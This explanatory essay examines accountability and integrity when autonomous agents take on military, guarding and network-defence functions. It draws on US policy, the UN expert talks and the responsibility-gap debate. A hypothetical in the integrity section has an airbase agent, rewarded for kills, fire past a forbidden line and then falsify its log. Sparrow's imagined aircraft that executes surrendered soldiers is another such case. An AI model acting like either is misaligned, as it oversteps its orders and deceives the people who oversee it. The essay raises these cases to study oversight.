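# Accountability and integrity as limits on what autonomous systems may do in military and security operations

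## What is delegated, and what accountability and integrity mean

Armed forces and security services use autonomous agents to patrol perimeters, identify targets, recommend strikes, defend computer networks and, in some cases, fire weapons. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Delegation means giving an agent part of an operation and the authority to carry it out. Whether a commander should delegate depends partly on how well the agent performs, but also on accountability and the agent's integrity. Accountability is the duty to explain an act to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An agent has integrity if it keeps to accepted rules, reports truthfully and has not been tampered with.

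Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated system follows prewritten rules and copes badly with unforeseen situations, while an autonomous one perceives, reasons and plans, fully or only in part. Military definitions mostly ignore this distinction. The Israeli Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, hunts radar transmitters without any need to reason. Noah Tan writes in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that it still arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it picks and attacks its targets without further human action.

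Newer systems do much more. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. This loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The US military's Maven Smart System combines sensor feeds and algorithms to help staff make operational decisions. Elliot Winter's JURIST article *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that an executive of Palantir, which built Maven, called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

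Pentagon policy is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the department approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). A November memo is meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Another memo sets near-term deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

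### Breaking an operation into functions

A function is one separable part of an operation. US forces divide a strike on a target that turns up at short notice into six functions: find a possible target, fix its location, track it as it moves, target it (choose a weapon and get approval), engage it (attack), and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Hussein was still alive, and US soldiers captured him that December. Carrying out the later steps quickly could not make up for whatever was wrong or out of date in the earlier ones, which is a reason to judge each function separately.

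The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference on defence against drones, applies the same six steps to non-kinetic means such as directed energy and information operations. Guarding and network defence can be divided into steps in much the same way. A guard patrols, detects someone, identifies them, issues a challenge, calls for help, perhaps uses force, and writes a report. A network defender watches traffic, flags something odd, decides whether it is an attack or a fault, isolates the affected machines and later restores them. An agent can do the watching and flagging while a person decides whether to isolate the machines.

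Target selection is the function that matters most in US policy on weapons. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or "specific target group". The weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank selected targets by priority, time the shot and home in on them. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

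That line can move during an operation without anyone deciding to move it. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected what they hit.

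The functions may also be spread across several machines. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the nodes that spot, validate and attack a target may all change with circumstances. Anyone deciding what to delegate therefore has to list the functions of the whole operation, because the specification of a single vehicle or program will leave some out.

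### How much the people do

A tool, such as a rifle or a pair of binoculars, does nothing until a person directs it. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Maven is mainly a system of this kind. An autonomous teammate is an agent that holds a role in a group with people and shares tasks with them. In the teams that Hagos and colleagues describe, people hand tasks to the agent and keep control of the overall mission.

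Product descriptions don't reliably show which of these a buyer is getting. Scale AI, a contractor, uses "agentic warfare" to describe systems that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, with AI agents as teammates that offer commanders courses of action. An agent that only offers courses of action is still decision support. It becomes a teammate in the fuller sense when it carries out some of them on its own authority, and Tan finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

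Human involvement comes at roughly three levels:

- A person approves each act. People who write about autonomy call this having a human "in the loop", and it roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapon.
- A person watches and can stop the agent, which otherwise proceeds. This is a human "on the loop", close to the Pentagon's operator-supervised autonomous weapon.
- A person sets the task, the area and the limits beforehand, and the agent does the rest. The human is "out of the loop".

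The directive also counts a weapon at the second level as autonomous, since once activated it can select and engage targets without further input. American policy has not required the first level. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of the directive before its 2023 revision, noted that the policy did not require a human in the loop and never used that phrase. The standard in the current text is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

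The same weapon can operate at different levels of autonomy. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Just Security uses the case to argue that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone.

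The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, where state delegations negotiate possible rules, took a different approach in the report it adopted on 4 September 2026. Its working characterisation covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that a system qualifies based on what it can do, regardless of its designer's purpose, and added that it still qualifies if people set a class of targets and the system picks within it.

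So a drone like the Altius could be a lethal autonomous weapon by the UN group's description while its owner runs it as a semi-autonomous one. The two descriptions differ less when it comes to approval, because the US directive also treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. When deciding whether to delegate a function, it helps to know both what the weapon can do and which mode it is in, because a supervisor can change the mode during a shift without changing the weapon's capability.

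### An invented airbase

The following team of four people and one autonomous agent is invented and not based on any real unit or incident. A base commander is in charge of an airbase and issues its standing orders. A shift supervisor runs each watch and decides which of the agent's functions are switched on. One operator watches the perimeter and the sky, and another watches the base's computer network. The agent is a single piece of software connected to cameras, an unarmed patrol vehicle, a launcher and the network controls.

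| Function | What the agent does | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Drives the vehicle round the perimeter, choosing its own route | Leaves a breach in the fence unseen |
| Classify intruders | Labels a person near the fence as staff, civilian or suspected attacker | Sends armed guards after a lost hiker |
| Classify drones | Labels an approaching drone as friendly, civilian or hostile | Marks a hobbyist's drone, or one of the base's own, as an attack |
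| Fire an interceptor | Launches a small missile at a drone | Kills someone with the missile or the debris |
| Isolate the network | Cuts off any part of the base network that appears compromised | Cuts off the control tower or the clinic |
| Report | Alerts the operators and logs what it detected and did | Gives the team, and any later inquiry, a false account |

The table leaves out how much a person must do for each function because the commander has to decide that, and the answer can differ from row to row. Few people would object to the agent choosing its own patrol route, but many would want a person to approve a launch. If twenty drones arrive together, however, there may be no time to approve each shot, which makes the case for moving that function to the second level much stronger.

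Written policy may also apply different rules to different functions of the same agent. If this were an American base, the Department of Defense's weapons directive would apply to the interceptor but not to the network function or the patrol vehicle, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. The commander could not assume that approval for one function had any bearing on the others.

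### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People often use these words interchangeably, but they can apply to different people after an accident, such as the agent shooting down a farmer's crop-spraying drone outside the fence.

Accountability is the duty to explain an act to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The shift supervisor left the interceptor in a mode that needed no approval, and she must now explain that choice to an investigating officer who can remove her from her post.

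Responsibility means that an act and its results are properly attributed to someone, morally or legally. If an operator typed in the wrong boundary for the firing zone and ignored a warning about it, the loss of the drone is properly attributed to him, even if the supervisor is the one who explains it.

Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to compensate. The state may owe the farmer the price of the drone even if nobody on the base did anything blameworthy.

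The agent can help with the first of these by supplying a log. But a log is only evidence, and people still have the duty to explain. This is because an investigating officer can switch a program off or have it retrained but cannot discipline it in any ordinary sense. Some philosophers argue that this leaves certain harms for which no person can fairly be blamed, which they call the responsibility gap.

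### Integrity

Discussions of integrity in a team usually start from an account of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed the factors that earlier writers thought made a person trustworthy and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an excellent analyst to do technical work but not to make first contact with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts you, as a mentor wants to help a protégé without any reward. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts you finds acceptable.

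Under that last definition, someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity unless the person trusting them accepts that principle. Mayer and colleagues add that people judge integrity partly by whether someone's actions match their words.

The account needs some adjustment to fit a machine. It deals with perceived integrity, which explains why people trust, but the airbase commander needs to know whether her trust is justified. Benevolence is hard to apply to a machine. It is uncertain whether the agent has anything like goodwill towards the commander, but she does not need to know if it reliably does what she has authorised and nothing she has forbidden. That leaves integrity, which for an agent has three parts.

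Keeping to accepted rules means the agent stays within its orders and the law, even when breaking them would get the job done faster. An agent that consistently followed a rule of its own, such as destroying as many drones as possible, would not meet this standard.

*Truthful reporting* means that the agent's reports to operators and its log match what it detected and did. If a camera was blind for ten minutes, the agent logs that gap rather than recording that nobody was at the fence.

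*Freedom from tampering.* This part comes from engineering and is absent from the 1995 account. An enemy might bribe a human guard, but could rewrite an agent's list of friendly drones overnight. The agent would then shoot at the wrong aircraft while still following its rules and reporting truthfully. The Pentagon's directive therefore requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that interference could cause.

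Ability does not guarantee accountability or integrity. Suppose the airbase agent classifies 99 drones in 100 correctly and almost never misses, and suppose its developers trained it by rewarding every hostile drone destroyed. One night a hostile drone hovers just beyond the line where the commander has forbidden fire. The agent shoots it down anyway, then logs its position as inside the line. Tests of classification and aim would not reveal this lapse, because the agent did both well. Its skill also makes the lapse harder to catch, since a less skilled agent might have missed or left a log that contradicted the radar. An agent that is less able but honest is easier to supervise. If it reports that it cannot tell a drone from a goose, the supervisor knows to have a person watch that screen.

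Predictability is not enough either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". The staff know they will be punished for bringing bad news, so nobody brings it. An agent that fires at every fast-moving object is predictable in the same unhelpful way. Mayer and colleagues also observe that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls remove the risk, which is more useful to the commander. A steel stop that keeps the launcher from turning towards the housing area protects the families there whether or not the agent has integrity, but it does not make the log true.

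## Finding which decisions the law leaves to people

The first step in deciding what to delegate is to sort the functions by how much legal judgment each involves. Choosing a patrol route involves almost none, while firing at a drone above a village involves a good deal, because someone has to decide whether stopping the drone is worth the danger to the people underneath.

For each function, the airbase commander can ask whether the legal answer depends on facts that a sensor can measure or on a judgment about purposes and values. An agent can measure a drone's speed and count the people below it, but it cannot measure whether the risk to them is acceptable. She may be able to make that judgment in advance, for instance by forbidding any launch while people are in the car park. The agent then applies her judgment, which remains sound only while the circumstances she had in mind hold.

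She also needs to know which body of law applies. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs attacks in an armed conflict. The stricter rules on policing apply in peacetime and to ordinary crime during a war. A guard at the fence could meet an enemy commando and a copper thief on the same night, and different rules would govern shooting each of them.

### The rules on attack

The three most important rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their fullest treaty wording is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey never joined that protocol, although the United States accepts versions of all three rules as binding.

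Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker may not target fighters who have surrendered or been left helpless by wounds. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.

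An agent can identify some military objectives. A tank is military by nature and looks like a tank wherever it is, so recognising one is mostly an image classification problem. Ships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which works because few civilian objects fly at a warship that fast. A school with soldiers in it is harder to identify, because it is a military objective only through its use and stops being one when they leave. People are harder still to classify. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats, and if he is a fighter he may be about to surrender. When the possible target is a person, an agent can supply facts, such as that someone is carrying a long object towards the gate, but a human has to decide what those facts mean.

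A classifier may give a 93% chance that a target is hostile, but the rule on doubt sets no percentage at which doubt ends. Whoever chooses the firing threshold therefore decides how much risk of killing a civilian to accept. An engineer may make that choice months before an attack without realising that it is a legal one.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose an enemy radar stands next to a block of flats, and software estimates that a strike would kill three residents. The software may be very good at estimating deaths, since they depend on blast, building materials and the time of day. But the value of destroying the radar depends on the commander's plan. Destroying it the day before an air assault might save dozens of aircrew, while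 destroying it a week after the front has moved might achieve almost nothing.

Even an agent that knew the whole plan would have no agreed rate for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. That standard allows for error, but it assumes that a person made the assessment.

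One argument for delegating part of the decision anyway is that people under fire judge badly, while a commander could think the values through beforehand and write them down. This works well when no civilian casualties are expected, because an instruction such as "fire only if nobody is in the debris area" doesn't require weighing casualties against military advantage. It works much less well when three casualties are expected and the advantage changes by the hour.

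The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An agent could carry out some of these duties better than a person, such as checking a target until the last second and steering a missile into a field if a bus appeared. Choosing between tactics is harder to hand over. The best precaution is often to wait until workers go home or to send troops instead, and an agent that controls one launcher has neither the authority nor the information to make that choice.

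An agent can carry out parts of distinction and precautions in narrow settings, but for proportionality it can mostly supply estimates or apply a limit that a person has set. A system that only supplies facts may still fall under the rules on weapons. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which could fire without the data. Earlier drafts of the UN description of a lethal autonomous weapon would have excluded the station because they covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the adopted version covers components "operating together". Sari warns that states may therefore have to treat sensors and analysis software as parts of a weapon, and review their legality, merely because they could feed into its targeting.

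### Guarding and policing

Police and guards work under a much tighter rule than soldiers at war, who may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms allow the intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", so a guard may not shoot a thief who is running away with a laptop. The principles also call for a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless that would be pointless or would put someone in danger. They are not a treaty, but courts and national laws draw on them.

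An agent could help a guard keep to this rule. It could spot a knife, measure the distance to the nearest person and give a warning in five languages. But no one can show that killing was unavoidable unless someone considered the alternatives, and these change as the person with the knife reacts. A man who ignores a warning may be attacking, or he may be deaf, drunk or frightened, and talking to him for another minute may make killing him unnecessary.

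A machine also has no life of its own to protect. Police officers often justify a shooting by saying they feared for their lives, but that reason doesn't apply when a robot faces the suspect alone. If an intruder attacks the airbase's patrol vehicle with an iron bar, the right response is to accept the loss of the vehicle. Lethal force could be lawful only to save a person, such as a hostage.

San Francisco's 2022 debate over police robots shows how much depends on the exact conditions. A California law required the city's police to get local approval for their military-style equipment, including robots they already owned for bomb disposal and reconnaissance. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with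 guns but might send one in with explosives, as Dallas police did in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

The San Francisco robots were remote-controlled, so an officer would have made every decision to kill, but the policy still met fierce opposition. Saying that a risk "outweighs" other options suggests weighing one against the other, while "strictly unavoidable" means that no other option would work. An amendment narrowed the gap between these standards by requiring officers to try other force or de-escalation first, or to conclude that neither would work. It also limited the authority to a few senior officers. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, barred lethal use for the time being and sent the matter back to committee.

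A policy for an autonomous police robot would have to meet the same conditions without an officer there to judge whether they are met. It is hard to see how it could, because the judgment that nothing else will work depends heavily on the person in front of the robot.

### Defending a computer network

The law treats the parts of network defence differently. When the airbase agent cuts an infected computer off from the base's own network, it acts on equipment the base controls and attacks no one. The main legal concern is what depends on that equipment, such as the clinic or the control tower. The commander can address this in advance by listing the systems the agent must ask before cutting off. There is good reason to delegate the rest, because malicious software can spread through a network faster than an operator can read an alert.

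Striking back raises harder questions because it means entering or disabling somebody else's computers. The server an attack seems to come from may belong to a hospital in a third country, while the real attackers control it from elsewhere. In peacetime, a state may answer another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state stop. The responding state must be right that the other state was responsible, keep its response in proportion to the injury and, except in urgent cases, first call on that state to stop.

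In an armed conflict, the rules on attack may also apply. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. States disagree about whether that includes disabling a computer without physically breaking it. An agent can collect evidence for all these decisions by tracing addresses and comparing malicious code, but deciding that a foreign government is responsible is a political and legal judgment, and a mistake would have serious consequences. Blocking a hostile address at the base's own firewall raises none of these problems, so it belongs with isolation.

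### Does the law already require human control?

Since 2014, governments have argued about whether existing rules already require a person to control each use of a weapon. The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some landmines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The treaty deals with armed conflict, so these talks do not cover police robots.

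Supporters of new rules often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Roughly, it means that a person understands the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what the weapon will do, and can limit or stop it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, argues that the rules on attack bind people, who cannot obey them when using a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. In a working paper for the last round of expert talks, the ICRC (2026) supported a ban on using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It linked this ban to requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

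Other ICRC proposals go beyond existing law. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. No current treaty contains either rule in general form, so a commander who broke one today would not necessarily be acting unlawfully.

Many governments share at least part of this view. In March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani. Even if the law already requires control, Austria sees a reason for a treaty that repeats it. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate wanted legal clarity in place of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United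 Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The United States rejects a fixed standard of human control. In March its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Mako and Al-Thani find three recurring arguments in its statements. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards would hold back American forces against enemies who ignore those standards. The third is that people remain accountable in any case, because commanders set the mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon beforehand.

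The position makes some practical sense. A weapon that defends a base against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city, and one fixed threshold could suit neither. But the argument about enemies concerns what the law should be, so it cannot show what the law now requires. "Good faith" also focuses on the person's state of mind, and an operator could approve a strike in good faith with no idea what the weapon would do.

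Russia also opposes new restrictions, but it accepts the phrase "human control", which the United States refuses. Its delegate told the September meeting that human control is an important element in ensuring that these weapons comply with the law, and that each state should choose its form and methods. Accepting the phrase commits a state to very little if each state may define control for itself. According to the same United Nations transcript, Russia also claimed that such weapons can significantly reduce the harm that the law of war tries to prevent.

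Much of the dispute is about how much one human decision can cover. Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, and this supports the ICRC's view that a person has to make the judgment. But the protocol does not fix how long before impact they must decide, or how many targets one decision may include. If the shift supervisor switches the interceptor to automatic for ten minutes against a swarm she can see on radar, she has plausibly decided on one attack, but if she leaves it on for a month, it's hard to argue that she weighed the risk of a shot fired on the twenty-ninth day.

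The negotiators have discussed limits that would address this directly. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under its 18 December 2025 version, since replaced, states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also make sure people can switch it off in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

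### Accountability in the negotiating text

States found it easier to agree that people must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This is one of eleven guiding principles that the expert group adopted in 2019 and that the United States helped draft.

The December 2025 draft built on that principle by holding that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They should give operators understandable interfaces and train them in the weapons' limits. They must also have effective internal ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war.

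Under this principle, the airbase commander cannot end an inquiry by saying "the agent did it", but the principle does not specify which member of the team should answer instead. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. If that is right, a state cannot accept the principle while rejecting such control. The United States would reply that a commander can answer for the decision to use a weapon without controlling everything it does afterwards.

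The wording on control became weaker as the talks went on. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a November 2024 draft prohibited using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the wording stated instead that such judgement and control "is needed" for the weapons to comply with the law. In September 2026 delegates referred to the wording as "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control.

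The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the group's chair explaining other changes to the report the day before its adoption. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. The chair therefore removed the whole paragraph, which covered matters such as manufacturing weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He also revised two later paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations, and cut one of them back to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

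The group adopted its report by consensus. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but complained that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the text. France told the preparatory meeting that more work was needed on putting accountability into practice and on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

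Turkey joined the consensus but recorded a much narrower reading. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey's delegate said that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. She added that "must" in the report referred only to obligations that each state already had. So Human Rights Watch and Turkey could both approve of the wording on control while disagreeing about what it requires of a commander.

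### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98, though this figure included states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

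The consensus rule required more than a majority. JURIST reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covered the weapons. On 21 November the conference approved a draft final document that gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

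Some countries objected to the verb "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", said Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the work to separate weapons that the law of war forbids from those that states may use under regulation. Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

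The conference changed no legal duties, so the existing rules on attack still apply to anyone deciding what to delegate now. Any new rules are at least two years away. Even so, the mandate is a reason to avoid building a base's defences around a practice that many states want to forbid, such as letting a weapon select people as targets.

### Sorting the airbase's functions

No treaty lists the functions an agent may carry out, and a military lawyer might classify one or two of the entries below differently. The table also includes two functions that the airbase agent does not yet have but that someone will probably suggest.

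| Function | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Open to delegation | The vehicle is unarmed, and choosing a route requires no judgment about force |
| Classify intruders | Open to delegation | The label is information for a guard, who still has to judge the threat |
| Use lethal force on an intruder | Reserved to a person | In policing, someone must judge that nothing else will save a life; in war, someone must judge whether the person is a lawful target |
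| Classify drones | Open to delegation while a person approves each launch | The label is evidence; if it triggers a launch by itself, this function becomes contested too |
| Fire an interceptor | Contested | States disagree about how much human control a launch needs, and falling debris can kill |
| Isolate the network | Open to delegation | The base controls the equipment, and the commander can exempt the tower and the clinic |
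| Strike back at another network | Reserved to a person | Someone must decide who is responsible and whether the response is lawful and proportionate |
| Report | Open to delegation | The agent can write the log, but a person must explain what happened |

Firing the interceptor is the hardest decision to classify. American policy could allow the agent to fire by itself if the commander had exercised appropriate judgment beforehand. The ICRC's proposals might allow it too, since the target is an object and the commander can limit the area and the time. But they would allow it only against objects that are military by nature, such as a purpose-built attack drone. A shop-bought quadcopter that an enemy soldier is using to direct artillery is military only by use, so a person would have to decide to shoot it down. The two may look much the same on the base's radar, and the agent would have to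 tell them apart before anyone knew which rule applied.

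## Asking whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what the agent does

Even if the law allows an agent to fire by itself, there may be nobody who deserves blame when it kills the wrong person. Philosophers disagree about whether such responsibility gaps exist and, if they do, whether they make autonomous weapons wrong to use. Their dispute is about moral blame, and the law has its own ways of assigning liability.

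### Why there might be a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the problem using mostly civilian machines. People usually hold a machine's operator responsible as long as it works as its manufacturer specified. If someone burns their house down with a candle, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. In both cases responsibility goes to whoever had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between actions. When nobody had enough control, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, people call it an accident and society bears the loss.

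Machines that learn while they work make it harder to blame anyone fairly. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that, and neither did the manufacturer, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. It is also hard to call the delay a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will do well on average, but it can't use that proof to predict any particular failure.

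Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and wanted morality and law to adapt to them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a much stronger conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no targeting error, its orders are clear, and it acts for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

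Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. In a just war, someone must be responsible for the deaths.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. The designers of a highly autonomous weapon cannot control or foresee what it will choose to do.
4. The commander who sends it out cannot either.
5. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
6. So nobody is responsible for the deaths it chooses to cause, and it is wrong to use it.

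Sparrow bases the demand for a responsible person on respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, since no one can prosecute a war crime without a suspect. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

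One could reject this demand and hold that an army owes its enemies care and a fair share of the risks, but not someone to blame for every death. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than artillery does, civilians might reasonably prefer it, even if its rare mistakes were nobody's fault. The families of those it killed would still deserve an explanation, and the commander could owe them one without being to blame.

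Sparrow then considers who might be responsible. If the designers warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes on that risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, blaming its designers is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander is a harder case. Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for the shells that miss, and he would say the same of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But he thinks a highly autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it chooses its targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it. He therefore argues that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon's autonomy increases.

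Sparrow argues that the weapon itself could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering that moves other people. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine instead.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for them. This comparison may not help him, because most people would severely blame an officer who gave a child a rifle. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for using the child and not for each killing. But if blaming the officer for using a child is enough, blaming an officer for using these weapons may be enough too.

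It is also unclear which weapons the argument covers. Sparrow thought the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, and he admitted that what it means for a machine to be able to choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". A commander therefore has no test for whether the argument applies to her agent. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow allowed that none of the criticisms he had examined to that point ruled out constrained uses against particular sorts of targets. He then turned to a new argument from respect.

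### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed closing the responsibility gap with a "moral gambit". The people who design, build or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody can predict, and they agree beforehand to take moral responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard thereby reject the idea that people can be responsible only for results they could foresee. Someone who knows that a weapon may go wrong unpredictably has still foreseen a risk, and blaming them is less unfair if they volunteered to take responsibility.

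*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) describes the proposal's safeguards. The weapon's workings must be interpretable, and the people deciding whether to use it must understand them and weigh the risks and benefits before each use. There must also be audits and a way to correct mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal one the volunteer would be gambling with other people's lives.

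Guilt doesn't transfer as easily as debt. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but the default is not the guarantor's wrongdoing. Similarly, an officer who promises to answer for a death the agent causes may not deserve the blame for it. It also isn't clear how freely an officer could make this promise if refusing would hurt her career.

Chomanski worries most that armed forces would not enforce the safeguards, because they rarely punish their own people. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and then called it a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 report in which Amnesty International found that commanders decide whether a case goes to trial,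 even though an investigation may call their own judgment into question. If the system works this way, an officer could accept responsibility for a weapon and be fairly confident of avoiding punishment.

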